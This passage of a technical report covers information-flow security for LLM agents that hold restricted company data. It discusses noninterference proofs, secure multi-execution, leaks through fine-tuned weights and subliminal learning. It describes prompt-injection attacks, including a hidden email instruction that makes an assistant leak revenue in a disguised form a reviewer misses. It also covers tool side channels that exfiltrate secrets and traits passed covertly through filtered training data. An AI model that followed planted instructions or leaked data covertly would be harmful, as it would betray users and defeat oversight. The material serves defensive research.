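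To put this in symbols, write μ(o) for the probability that a run with closure list h finishes and shows the reader o, and ν(o) for the same probability with list h′. Each set of probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability that the run does not finish, either because it goes on forever or because the interpreter stops it. The property holds if, for any such pair of runs, there is a single function ω with

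μ(o) ≤ ω(o) and ν(o) ≤ ω(o) for every o, and Σ ω(o) ≤ 1.

One can think of ω as the distribution both runs might have had if they had finished more often. A pair of runs satisfies the property if the sum, over all outcomes, of the larger of the two runs' probabilities is at most 1.

For example, suppose the assistant picks one of two greetings by coin toss, and the interpreter stops the run if the greeting is "Hello all" and Heron is on the list.

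| Outcome | Heron not on the list | Heron on the list | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello all" | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "Good morning" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The run does not finish | 0 | 0.5 | Not counted |

The total is 1, so the pair passes. A simpler definition would compare only the runs that finish and require the same distribution in both cases. Garby and colleagues tried that definition and found it incorrect. In this example, "Good morning" makes up half the finished runs in one case and all of them in the other. The simpler definition would therefore reject the program, even though the list affects only whether the run finishes.

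If both runs always finish, the property becomes ordinary probabilistic noninterference. Otherwise, the leak has a limit. Write d and d′ for the probabilities that the two runs do not finish. The total variation distance over the finished outcomes satisfies

½ Σ |μ(o) − ν(o)| ≤ (d + d′) / 2.

This follows from the test with the larger probabilities. The sum of the absolute differences equals twice the sum of the larger values, minus the sums of μ and ν. Because the larger values sum to at most 1, the result is at most 2 − (1 − d) − (1 − d′) = d + d′. Halving this gives the bound. If the assistant fails to finish 2% of the time with one list and 10% of the time with the other, the distance is at most (0.02 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.06.

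The bound leaves out what staff learn when no note arrives. If they can tell that a run failed, "no note" is another outcome, and its probability differs by 0.08 between the two lists. Including it adds half of that difference, 0.04, to the bound, so the distance can reach 0.10. An employee who thinks the two lists equally likely could then guess correctly up to 55% of the time. Posting a standard note after a failed run would not help if staff can tell it from an ordinary one.

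Repetition increases this advantage, as it did with the archiving sentence. Suppose failures are more common when Heron is on the list. An employee who guesses "on the list" whenever at least one of ten weekly notes fails to arrive would then be right about 73% of the time. The company should measure how often runs fail with different closure lists and report those rates alongside the theorem.

The theorem also covers only one run at a time. If a scheduler restarts failed jobs, or an employee can submit the same request repeatedly, each attempt can reveal another bit, as in CaMeL's retry loop. The retry loop must either run inside the language, where the interpreter tracks labels, or finish before the agent opens anything restricted.

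### What the Lean proof covers

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Garby and colleagues used it to write both the LLMbda interpreter and the proof that every LLMbda program has the property above, so the theorems apply to the same interpreter that runs an agent.

The proof takes ω to be the distribution over observations under a second version of the language's rules. In this version, the interpreter skips a computation as soon as its label becomes restricted for the reader, and substitutes a dummy value. Skipping can only make a run more likely to finish, so ω gives each observation at least as much probability as the original rules do. The distribution is also the same for both closure lists, because the second version never uses their contents.

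The theorem covers agents that write and run code. When the model returns a program, the interpreter runs it under the label of the conversation that produced it. If the closure list is in that conversation, everything the program computes is restricted, and a label check on the tool stops the program from posting to all staff. If the conversation is public, the program starts with a public label and may open the list later, subject to the same rules as any other program. The proof makes no assumption about how the interpreter parses a reply, so the theorem holds even when the reply is malicious.

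The proof's main assumption is that the probability of each response depends only on the conversation shown to the model, and that each draw is independent of the others. TACIT requires much the same of its `chat` call. Memory in the service or shared batches can break this condition. The probabilities also have to be the same in both runs, so the theorem doesn't cover restricted data in the weights. The proof doesn't cover the code that contacts the model over the network, and treats it as a fixed function.

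The company has to label every source correctly, put label checks on the tools that send data out, and check when those tools act. LLMbda treats a tool as a function that returns a new state, and the theorem compares only the final states of runs that finish. A real email tool may send a message immediately, before the interpreter stops the run. To stay within the theorem, the company could hold outgoing messages until the run has finished. The theorem does not cover how long a run takes, so shared caches can still reveal information through response times.

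### Results on the banking benchmark

Garby and colleagues wrote an agent called Randori in LLMbda and tested it on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. Randori avoids CaMeL's retry problem by first writing a plan, running it on invented data, and repairing it until it runs without errors. It then writes a final plan, which runs on the real data. As long as the invented data do not depend on the closure list, neither do the errors and repairs. However, the trial runs do not raise information-flow errors, so a plan may break an information-flow rule for the first time in the real run.

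The table gives the share of tasks completed without an attack, over three repetitions. The CaMeL figures come from the same researchers' own runs.

| System | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.7-plus | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori, checks on | 75.0% | 75.0% | 64.6% |
| Randori, checks on, no endorsement | Not reported | 62.5% | 54.2% |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 66.7% | Not reported | 70.8% |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 37.5% | Not reported | 37.5% |

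With its checks on, Randori performed about as well as CaMeL with its checks off, and much better than CaMeL with them on. The confidence intervals are wide, at about 19 to 27 percentage points on either side. The comparison also favours Randori in two ways. Its tools enforce simpler and somewhat looser policies than CaMeL's, and its plans may use endorsement, an explicit command that marks untrusted data as trusted. In one type of task, the agent must pay a bill described in a file, which Randori's policies block unless the plan endorses the file's contents. The gap is therefore weak evidence that LLMbda's tracking, though stricter than CaMeL's, reduces performance less.

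Garby and colleagues paired each task with nine planted instructions and ran the resulting 144 pairs three times on each of the three models. Only two of the 1,296 attacks succeeded against Randori, both from the same pair with GPT-5.2. In that pair, the user asked the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file whose contents the attacker had replaced. Without endorsement, the checks block this attack.

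Most of this resistance does not depend on tracking labels. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack requires a tool call or file that the user's task would never involve, so a planner that writes its plan before reading untrusted data will normally leave that call or file out. Even with its policy checks off, CaMeL resisted 617 of the 622 attacks in the runs that finished.

The benchmark scores whether the agent did what the planted text asked, such as sending money to the attacker. It doesn't test whether outputs depend on restricted data, which is what the company needs to know, because no trial changes a restricted value, such as the account balance, and compares the outputs. An agent that ignored the attacker would get the same score whether or not its payment messages varied with the balance. Nearly all of Randori's tool policies concern whether data are trustworthy, and only the one for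 sending money also checks whether the recipient may read the details.

A second theorem shows that endorsement, which marks data as trusted, cannot release anything restricted, whatever the attacker writes. The theorem depends on the same assumptions about the model and the labels, and none of the 1,296 trials tested those assumptions.

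## Answering from a run that never receives the restricted data

Label tracking follows the closure list through the agent and stops it at the sinks. The company can instead keep the list out of the run that writes the note. That run's context then contains nothing that staff may not read, so nobody has to work out what the model does with it.

But the same assistant also has to write the directors' briefing, which needs the list. In *Noninterference Through Secure Multi-Execution*, Devriese and Piessens (2010) solve this problem for ordinary programs by running the whole program once for each label.

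### One run per clearance

Secure multi-execution leaves the program as it is and changes only what happens when it reads or writes:

- A run receives the real value of an input only if the run's label is at least as strict as the input's. Otherwise it receives a default value, which is the same whatever the real value is.
- A run produces an output only if the sink has the run's own label. It skips all other outputs.
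- If a run needs an input with a less strict label, it waits until the run at that label has read the input, and then reuses the value.

Suppose the assistant executes this plan:

```
1  staff = read_file("directory")
2  closing = read_file("closures")
3  note = model("Write the weekly note.", staff, closing)
4  briefing = model("Brief the directors.", staff, closing)
5  post_note(note)
6  save_file("directors/briefing", briefing)
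```

| Line | Public run | Directors' run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the directory | Reuses the text from the public run |
| 2 | Receives the default value | Reads the closure list |
| 3 | The model writes a note from the directory | The model writes a note from both files |
| 4 | The model writes a briefing without the list | The model writes a briefing from both files |
| 5 | Posts its note to all staff | Skips the line |
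| 6 | Skips the line | Saves its briefing for the directors |

A static checker would reject line 5, and CaMeL would refuse it, because the model call on line 3 takes the closure list as an input. Under secure multi-execution, both runs finish without a refusal. Staff get the note from the run that never received the list, and the directors get the briefing from the run that did. The directors' version of the note and the public version of the briefing are not sent to anyone.

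### Why the model can stay a black box

The public run can post to staff but never receives the closure list. The directors' run receives the list but cannot post to staff. Write A(p, h) for what the agent would post in an ordinary run with public inputs p and restricted data h, and ⊥ for the default value. Under secure multi-execution, staff observe

F(p, h) = A(p, ⊥).

The restricted data do not appear on the right-hand side, so F(p, h) = F(p, h′) for any two closure lists h and h′. If the model samples its words, the same reasoning gives probabilistic noninterference, as long as the random numbers do not depend on the list.

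The argument holds for any A, whether it is written code, a trained model or a planner that is trying to leak. However, it requires that no information from the list reach the public run by any route, including the weights and any state that the model service keeps.

Devriese and Piessens prove the result for a small deterministic language, with the runs executed one after another, starting from the least strict label. Because the public run never waits for the directors' run under that schedule, the proof also covers timing and programs that never finish. LLMbda's theorem covers neither. Devriese and Piessens expect the idea to extend to randomized programs but do not prove this formally.

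Secure multi-execution has also been proven not to change the behavior of programs that were already safe. For example, the static checker described earlier rejects code that adds the same sentence to the note whether or not Heron is on the list, but secure multi-execution runs that code and posts the same note as an ordinary run would. According to *Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020), all the techniques then known for enforcing noninterference without such false alarms were based on multi-execution.

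### Choosing the default value

A program that leaks will also run, but it will behave differently. The short program from the previous section posts "All projects continue as planned" unless Heron is on the list. If the default value is an empty list, the public run posts that sentence every week, including the week before Heron closes. The note then reveals no restricted data, but it may be false.

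An empty list is a poor default because a program or model can mistake it for real information. It is safer to give a language model a plain statement, such as "This file is not available", and an instruction not to make claims about project closures. The wording must never vary with the restricted data. If the closure file exists only when the directors are planning closures, answering "access denied" in some weeks and "no such file" in others would reveal their plans.

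File names, sizes and dates need the same care. *SecureClaw* (2026) describes an agent that uses opaque handles in place of protected values. Its security analysis lists what the handles may disclose, such as the data's type and the handle's expiry time, none of which a fixed sentence would reveal.

The start of the public run must not depend on the list either. If a director asks for a note only in weeks when a project closes, the note's arrival reveals the closure, however carefully the assistant words the note. Starting the run on a fixed weekly schedule avoids this.

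### How many runs the agent needs

With two labels, the agent runs twice. If the labels are sets of readers, n people can require up to 2ⁿ runs, which is more than a million for a department of 20. *Multi-Execution Lattices Fast and Slow* (2021) uses the join of every subset of the labels in the input, which also gives up to 2ⁿ combinations for n labels.

An agent seldom writes to more than a few groups, so it can limit its runs to the audiences it addresses. The run for an audience R receives a document with reader set S only if everyone in R is also in S (R ⊆ S). FIDES applies the same check to outgoing data, whereas this method applies it to the data a run receives.

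Many audiences also lead to the same run. In the earlier example, A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another. The four people form 15 non-empty audiences, but there are only four different selections of documents:

| Audience includes | First document | Second document | Number of audiences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both A and D | Left out | Left out | 4 |
| A but not D | Included | Left out | 4 |
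| D but not A | Left out | Included | 4 |
| Neither A nor D | Included | Included | 3 |

Devriese and Piessens measured the overhead of using two labels in a JavaScript engine. Running a program twice in sequence at least doubled the time on most benchmarks but needed little extra memory. Running both copies in parallel on a two-core computer added 2% to 25% to the time and 50% to 100% to the memory. One benchmark finished sooner than normal because one copy could work while the other waited for input. These figures are a poor guide to the overhead for an agent, which is likely to come mainly from model calls. Two complete runs can need twice as many calls, which hardly matters for a weekly note but would matter for an assistant that answers questions all day. One run is enough when only the employee who asked the question will read the answer.

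### A reply that Bob will read

An email assistant that drafts replies for a user named Alice shows how this works with a single run. The example comes from *Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Microsoft. The assistant searches Alice's mailbox for passages related to the conversation and adds the best matches to the model's context, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Alice is allowed to read everything in her mailbox, so an access check on her always passes.

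In a worked scenario from Bhatt and colleagues, Bob sends Alice an ordinary-looking email with a hidden instruction to look up a project's revenue and include it in the reply in disguised form. Alice asks the assistant to draft an answer. The search treats Bob's text as part of the request and retrieves the revenue, and the model follows the instruction. Alice reads the draft, finds nothing wrong and sends it. Bhatt and colleagues do not measure how often this would succeed, but the scenario shows why human approval is weak protection when the reviewer cannot recognise the encoding.

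Bhatt and colleagues add that such encodings can also defeat CaMeL's policies. This is a fair objection to policies that inspect a draft's wording, but it seems too strong for a policy that checks who may read the draft's sources, because disguising the revenue does not change its label.

Their remedy is to check that everyone involved may read each retrieved passage. When Alice replies to Bob, the assistant may use a passage only if both may read it. If Bob has copied in Charlie, Charlie must be allowed to read it too. For a shared document, the check covers everyone who can open the document. The assistant leaves out any passage that fails the check or, if Alice reviews the drafts, asks for her consent to use it, which makes its use a deliberate release. Any fine-tuned model the assistant uses must also have been trained only on documents that all of them may read.

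Under this rule, the hidden instruction can stay in the context and the model can obey it, but the model can't disclose the revenue because the context doesn't contain it. The rule would also fix the problem with Channel Agent in Teams.

The search has to remove restricted documents before it ranks the rest. Suppose it instead picks the five best matches for "project changes" and then removes those that Bob may not read. If a restricted document about Heron is among the five, the model receives four passages. If that document had never mentioned project changes, a fifth public passage would have taken its place, and the draft might have been different.

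As with FIDES, the user's own instruction needs the check too, because "Reply to Bob, but don't mention that Heron is closing" puts the secret into the context without any retrieval. The rule depends on accurate lists of who may read each document, as Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge.

### Runs that disagree

Two runs of a language model rarely produce the same text, so the directors' briefing may mention "the reminder in this week's note" when the reminder appeared only in the version that nobody received. This mismatch can confuse the directors, but it does not weaken the guarantee. A better approach is to finish the public run first and give the posted note to the directors' run, which is allowed because public data may always move to a stricter label. Giving both runs the same random numbers would not prevent the mismatch, because their contexts differ and so do the probabilities of the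 next word.

The runs may also need different inputs. If Heron is on the closure list, the directors' run may look up Heron's manager in the directory, which the public run had no reason to do. Under the original rules, the directors' run then waits forever for the public run to make the same lookup. The company could let the directors' run read the directory directly, as long as the lookup leaves no trace that staff can observe, such as a "last opened" date.

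Each action that affects the world must happen only once. Posting the note is simple because only the public run may do it. Booking a room is harder because the call changes the calendar and returns a confirmation that later steps need. Devriese and Piessens treat such a call as an input. The run at the call's own label makes the booking, and runs with stricter labels reuse the confirmation. But if the directors' run asks for a larger room than the public run did, the reused confirmation does not match its request.

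Anything the runs share, such as saved memory, can carry information from the list into the note. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes SEAGENT, which keeps separate context, tool responses and memory for each user. That separates a director from an employee, but it doesn't separate a director's confidential work from the all-staff note she requests an hour later. If the company divides the memory by clearance instead, the directors' run may read the public memory but must write only to its own. The same rule applies to temporary files and prompt caches.

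### One copy of a tool per audience

*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) applies multi-execution to an agent's tools to guard against malicious code hidden in a tool from an outside publisher. A digital signature proves who released the tool but not what it does. In the paper's main example, the tool extracts text from scanned documents by sending them to an outside service. One call gives the tool an invoice, which the service may read, and a salary sheet, which it may not. The hidden code adds the salary sheet to the request about the invoice.

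Their system, called germline execution, handles each call in disposable copies of the tool, made from a clean process that has never held user data. For this call it makes two:

1. The copy for the outside service receives the invoice, plus the name of the salary sheet with no contents. A trusted program called the broker delivers its request and records the reply.
2. The copy for the agent receives both documents. The broker never delivers its requests to the service. If a request matches the recorded one, the broker returns the recorded reply, and otherwise it returns a placeholder.

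The service therefore gets one request, from a copy that never held the salary sheet. Both copies use the same frozen clock and random seed, so a tool whose requests don't depend on the sheet makes the same request in each. In a test with such a tool, which read the clock and drew a random number, comparing the copies' requests wrongly identified a leak in all 20 runs without this precaution and in none with it. Anything the tool saves goes into a separate store for each clearance.

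The system uses the destinations that the tool declared in advance to choose which copies to run. Running the copy with both documents first, and the other only if the first tried to contact the service, would take less computation. However, the restricted document could then determine whether the service receives a request, which reveals one bit per call. Aun and colleagues built a tool to exploit this, and the service recovered all 64 bits of a secret over 64 calls. It recovered none when the copies were chosen in advance. The company faces the same problem if the directors' run determines who gets a message. If the assistant starts a run for Heron's manager only when Heron is on the list, he can infer that it is on the list from receiving any message, even one about parking.

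Aun and colleagues also prove that no system can manage with fewer copies if it treats the tool as a black box, chooses the copies in advance and leaves honest tools' results unchanged. They then compared defences on 51 attack cases, each run three times:

| Defence | Attack runs with a detected leak |
|---|---|
| Signature check only | 74.5% |
| Signature check and labels on tool results | 70.6% |
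| The same, with limits on files and destinations | 33.3% |
| The same, with a new process for every call | 9.8% |
| One clean copy per call, holding all the inputs | 5.9% |
| Germline execution | 0% |

The last two rows are the most informative because they differ in whether the system divides the inputs between copies. The researchers wrote the attacks themselves and counted a leak only when a planted secret reached a forbidden destination in a form their detector could decode. The count of zero leaks therefore supports the proof but could not replace it.

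The overhead was small, since 31 of 33 ordinary calls needed only one copy and each extra copy added about 56 milliseconds. A company whose documents have many different reader sets would need more copies. The proof does not cover timing, which one copy could use to signal to another at 38 to 48 bits per second when they ran in parallel. Running them in sequence cut this rate to at most 0.61 bits per second.

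Germline execution would not be enough for the weekly note, because it runs separate copies of each tool but not of the model. The proof treats the arguments of each call as public. If the planner has read the closure list and puts a project's name into a web search, every copy of the search tool receives that name. The company would also have to run the planner once per clearance. Aun and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint by I. Adams that proposes multi-execution for language models.

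### Tasks that need the restricted facts

An agent running without the closure list cannot tell staff how many projects will close, or choose which project managers to invite to a meeting based on whether their projects are on the list. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, in *Secure Multi-Execution*, describe a version of this method that allows declassification, but the company then has to decide what to release.

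The public run may also produce text that the directors would rather leave out. If the directory shows two vacancies on Heron, the note may encourage staff to apply for them a week before the project closes. A director who reads the draft will be tempted to delete that line. If she does, the note that staff receive depends on the closure list, even though no model read the list. Withholding the note has the same effect. To keep the guarantee, the company has to have someone who has not seen the list review the note, and that person will leave the vacancies in.

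## Restricted data in the model's weights

The run that writes the weekly note never opens the closure list, but it does use the model's weights. Suppose the company has fine-tuned the model, continuing its training on a smaller set of internal documents that includes last quarter's closure memos. Write W(h) for the weights that result when the restricted documents are h. Even under secure multi-execution, staff now observe

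F(p, h) = A(p, ⊥, W(h)).

If a model was trained on restricted data, its output can depend on that data through the weights, and a check on the context cannot remove this dependence. FIDES would label every message in the conversation "all staff" and let the note through. Its guarantee does not apply here because Costa and colleagues assume that the model is public.

Companies still have reasons to fine-tune. According to Bhatt and colleagues, fine-tuning embeds knowledge of a field more effectively than retrieving documents for each question, and it shortens the context, which makes each answer cheaper. Companies typically use it to complete code in the style of internal repositories and to draft documents from company templates.

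### What a fine-tuned model can disclose

Bhatt and colleagues describe a company that fine-tunes a model on all its internal data, including pay policies that only the personnel department may read. Bob works in another department and can use the model. He may extract the policies with carefully chosen prompts, or come across them while asking for help with an ordinary email. File access checks don't stop him in either case, because he never opens a file.

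The disclosure can be verbatim or paraphrased. A model trained on closure memos might advise staff to finish their work on Heron soon without ever reproducing a sentence from the memos. An attacker can also use membership inference, which tests whether a particular document was in the training data. An employee may need only this test to learn that Heron is at risk, since a memo about winding it down probably wouldn't exist if Heron were safe.

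Bhatt and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models reproduced training text word for word, and in which memorisation increased with the size of the model and of the training set. They argue that a fine-tuned model could also disclose restricted data in paraphrase, because fine-tuning is meant to make a model absorb the patterns in its training data. This is a good argument that such leaks can happen, but they do not measure leak rates, so the company has no estimate of how often leaks would occur.

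A small experiment shows how much detail weights can hold. In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 180 million parameters on 400 invented biographies, each with an age, a profession, a hobby and a salary. After about 25 passes through the data, the model recalled the facts perfectly. The conditions favoured memorisation, because the training repeated the same short facts many times and the test asked for exactly those facts. But the model was tiny by current standards, and a closure list is much shorter than 400 biographies.

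Data-loss-prevention tools filter outputs for patterns such as account numbers, so they cannot tell whether an answer to Bob came from training data that Bob may not read. To be sound, a label system must treat the weights as one more input to every model call. If the closure memos were in the training data, the context has the label "three directors" before anyone types a word, and the model can no longer write to all staff.

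### A trait passed on through numbers

The company might instead search the training data for anything about closures and delete it. That would be enough if a model could learn only what its training text is about. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's output acquires a trait that the output never mentions. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with this procedure:

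1. Instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then have it continue sequences of random three-digit numbers.
2. Delete every reply that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal, in 50 different wordings and 100 times each.

The student often names the teacher's animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for four animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. Nief and colleagues found it in Qwen for several more animals. They trained Qwen on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves. When they used Qwen's default instructions in both training and testing, it mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of answers, against a baseline of 8.9%. With instructions that introduced it as ChatGPT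 at both stages, the figure reached 97.9%.

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the starting point that teacher and student share. In simplified form, suppose both start from the same weights, and a little training (or its equivalent) moves the teacher's weights by Δ. On the number prompts, the teacher's outputs change by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each weight. If the student learns to match those outputs by reducing the squared error, its first step is proportional to JᵀJΔ. The overlap between the student's step and the teacher's is

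Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The student's first step therefore never points away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. If the student starts from different weights, its own matrix J′ replaces one of the two matrices, and the overlap can be positive or negative. On this account, the effect requires the two models to share a base, and Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started from different weights.

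### Whether the models must share a base

If that condition were strict, a company could avoid subliminal learning by never training a model on the output of another with the same base. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested the condition on Pythia, a family of small open models. Some versions of Pythia differ only in their initial random weights, the order of their training text, or both. The researchers trained students on numbers from teachers with a favourite animal, and control students on numbers from teachers without one. They counted the students that gave the animal a higher probability than any control did. The last column gives the median gain among those students, in percentage points.

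| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes (Pythia 160M and 410M) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

When both properties differed, 5,010 students beat every control. Randomly shuffling the treated and control students gave a 95th percentile of 586 for that count, so chance is a poor explanation. Transfer across bases occurs in these models but is usually slight.

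*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between two larger models, OLMo and Qwen, in trials with three animals. In Qwen students of OLMo teachers, for example, the rate for dogs was 5.2%, against 10.1% before training. Those models had gone through instruction training, whereas Tang and colleagues used models that had not. Their strongest results across different Pythia models also often came after long training that damaged the student's general command of language. A different base therefore reduces the risk a great deal, but the evidence is too mixed for a certificate to treat it as a guarantee.

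The two groups of researchers who studied the training method also disagree. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a common technique that leaves the original weights W₀ alone and learns a small correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

Here r, the rank, limits how complex the correction can be, and α scales it. With Qwen's default instructions, the wolf preference was weak at low ranks, peaked at rank 32 and faded at higher ones. It disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights, and they concluded that it is a fragile by-product of LoRA. But Tang and colleagues observed transfer in Pythia while training all the weights, so avoiding LoRA is not a reliable defence.

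The fragility also makes the effect easy to miss. The 50.4% figure was measured with the default instructions, a short text introducing the model as Qwen. When the researchers left that text out of the test, the same student mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of its answers. If the company tested and deployed a model under different instructions, it could certify a model that shows the trait only after deployment.

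### What a content filter can certify

In the number experiments, the filter let through no reply that contained a word. Tang and colleagues looked for what carried the preference by replacing each number in the training data with a random draw that preserved only how often the teacher began a reply with each number. Students trained on the replacements still acquired 40% to 92% of the original preference in three Pythia models and 5% to 36% in four OLMo models. For Pythia, at least, much of the signal was that some numbers appeared slightly more often than others, which a reviewer reading the data line by line would have no reason to reject.

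Some training methods leave even less to inspect. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the training text and the teacher supplies only the probability it would have given to each possible next token, so the text may contain nothing the teacher wrote. Tang and colleagues used this method to pass a preference for bears from one model to another in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs from different generations of Qwen.

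The effect extends beyond numbers. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that Draganov and colleagues passed biases between model families through a plain dataset of concise answers, and that none of the defences they tried could reliably detect the biases in the data. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that, in models that handle images, a teacher passed preferences for animals and faces to a student through an unrelated task with pictures and numbers. The transfer grew stronger as the student trained on more of the teacher's data.

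All these experiments concern simple preferences and biases. None transmitted a specific fact, such as the name of a closing project, through a set of numbers, so they don't show that a model could recover the closure list from a spreadsheet of random digits. But noninterference rules out any dependence on restricted data, and a preference can depend on that data. If training on the directors' emails has made a model's outputs about Heron more negative, a student of that model may produce more negative outputs about Heron too.

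A content filter therefore shows only that the training data contain no text matching the filter. To certify that the weights do not depend on the closure list, the company has to know where each training example came from. Under the join, text written by a model takes the labels of that model's weights and of everything in its context. If the directors' model writes 10,000 sample customer replies, those replies keep the label "three directors" even if a reviewer finds them harmless, and any model trained on them gets the same label.

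### The all-documents rule

Bhatt and colleagues propose a rule that doesn't require inspecting the weights. Under this rule, a company that fine-tunes a public model on a set of documents may give the fine-tuned model to a user only if that user may read every document in the set. In this report's terms, the label of the weights is the intersection of the documents' reader sets.

To choose the documents, Bhatt and colleagues draw a graph that links each document to the people or groups who may read it. In an example with four documents and three employees, Ruth is a director, Omar works in payroll and Lena is an engineer.

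| Document | Ruth | Omar | Lena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff directory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Design manual | Yes | No | Yes |
| Closure list | Yes | No | No |
| Salary table | No | Yes | No |

The graph has seven links. A permitted combination of training data and users is a biclique, a group of documents and a group of people in which every person has a link to every document. If the company trains on all four documents, nobody may use the model, because no one can read both the closure list and the salary table. These are the combinations that the company cannot enlarge without breaking the rule:

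| Training documents | Permitted users | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Directory | Ruth, Omar, Lena | 3 |
| Directory, design manual | Ruth, Lena | 4 |
| Directory, design manual, closure list | Ruth | 3 |
| Directory, salary table | Omar | 2 |

If the company knows who should have the model, it only needs to go through the documents once and keep those that all the intended users may read. For Ruth and Lena, that leaves the directory and the design manual.

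If the company has no particular users in mind, Bhatt and colleagues suggest looking for the biclique with the most links, which balances the number of documents against the number of people. Finding it is NP-complete, meaning that no known method is fast for every large graph, so they use a shortcut. For each distinct set of readers that appears on some document, the method collects all documents that everyone in the set may read, then adds any other people who may read all of them. It keeps the result with the most links. In the example, each of the four documents has a different reader set, which gives the four rows above, and the method picks the model for Ruth and Lena. Microsoft offers an initial version of this approach in Copilot Tuning, which lets large organisations fine-tune models on their own data.

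The number of links is only a rough guide to usefulness. The directors may care far more about a model that can discuss closures than about one that Lena can also use. The count doesn't matter for the weekly note, because the readers are all staff and only the first row will do, even when Ruth requests it.

For a reader who is not allowed to see the closure list, the rule gives a noninterference argument. The training run never received the list, so W does not depend on it. This holds only if the rule covers every input that affects the weights, including those that are not documents in the graph. For example, if an engineer tries ten settings and keeps the model that scores best on questions about closures, the chosen weights depend on the list through those questions. The company therefore has to treat test questions used to choose a model as training data. It also has to label model-written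 text correctly, because a reply from the directors' model saved in an open folder would appear in the graph as readable by everyone.

Changing a document's permissions after training does not change the model's weights. If Lena loses access to the design manual, the rule requires the company to withdraw the model from her as well. If the directors discover that the manual had a page about Heron and restrict the manual, the company must either withdraw the model from every employee outside the new reader set or train another without the manual. The company therefore has to store the list of training documents with each set of weights and recompute the permitted users whenever a label changes.

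### Separable modules

Keeping a separate model for each audience is expensive, so several designs put restricted knowledge in parts that a company can add or leave out. El Feghali and colleagues mention two of them, AdapterSwap and FlexOlmo. AdapterSwap stores each field's knowledge in its own LoRA adapter and limits which adapters the system may load for a given user. FlexOlmo, which Shi and colleagues presented in 2025, is a mixture-of-experts model, in which different parts of a prompt go through different sub-networks. These sub-networks are trained independently, and whoever runs the model can include or exclude each one.

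Keeping restricted data in a separate module fits the one-run-per-clearance method well. The public run uses the base model alone, and the directors' run adds a module trained on the closure list. If everything in the public run was built without the list, leaving out the module removes the dependence completely. The company must check the shared parts carefully, because some restricted data may remain in them if it adjusts the base model after adding the directors' module, or uses the directors' questions to train the component that routes text between modules.

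Each module also needs a label. If one module were trained on both the closure list and the salary table, nobody would be allowed to use it. El Feghali and colleagues object that modules force a developer to withhold some parameters from a public release and distribute them securely to authorised users. This matters to a developer who publishes weights, but much less to a company that runs the assistant on its own servers and can refuse to load the directors' module in a public run.

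### Weights with a key

El Feghali and colleagues propose putting both levels of access into a single set of weights. In their tiered language models, a secret key is a list of swaps between some neurons and attention heads (small groups of weights that combine information from different positions in the text) and their counterparts in other layers. About 5% of the weights can move. The model runs in its public arrangement until someone applies the key, which rearranges the same weights into a second model.

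Training has two stages. In the first, both arrangements learn from public text, but the movable weights receive updates only through the keyed arrangement, so the public one learns to rely mainly on the other 95%. In the second stage, the fixed weights are frozen and the movable ones learn from private data through the keyed arrangement. The training minimises

loss on private data + β × drift of the public arrangement.

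The drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the public arrangement's predictions before and after private training. It is zero only if the predictions are identical. The factor β sets how heavily the training penalises drift.

In the test with invented biographies, the model recalled every fact in the keyed arrangement and none in the public arrangement. A larger version with 650 million parameters learned Spanish in the keyed arrangement but did not improve at Spanish in the public one. El Feghali and colleagues report that the method resists attempts to recover private abilities by further fine-tuning or with part of the key.

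These are strong results on recall, but they do not establish noninterference, because the public arrangement still computes with the movable weights, whose values now depend on the private data. The penalty makes the resulting change in its predictions small but not zero. If the public arrangement skipped those weights, its output could not depend on the private data, and the movable weights would in effect be a separable module.

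Applying swaps to a finished model destroys what it has learned, so a developer has to train a tiered model from the start. This adds as little as about 5% to the cost of initial training, but a company that rents a model or adapts an existing one cannot use the method.

### Refusal training and unlearning

Training a finished model to refuse questions about closures takes fewer resources. This changes what the model tends to answer, but the restricted data still influences its weights. El Feghali and colleagues recount a related 2024 experiment in which Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. A few demonstrations were enough to recover the locked abilities without the password.

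Refusals can leak restricted data even if nobody gets around them. If the assistant refuses to discuss Heron's future but discusses every other project's, staff can infer that Heron is closing. To prevent this, the company would have to train the same refusal for all projects, whether or not they are closing, and choose its wording and topics without looking at the list of closing projects.

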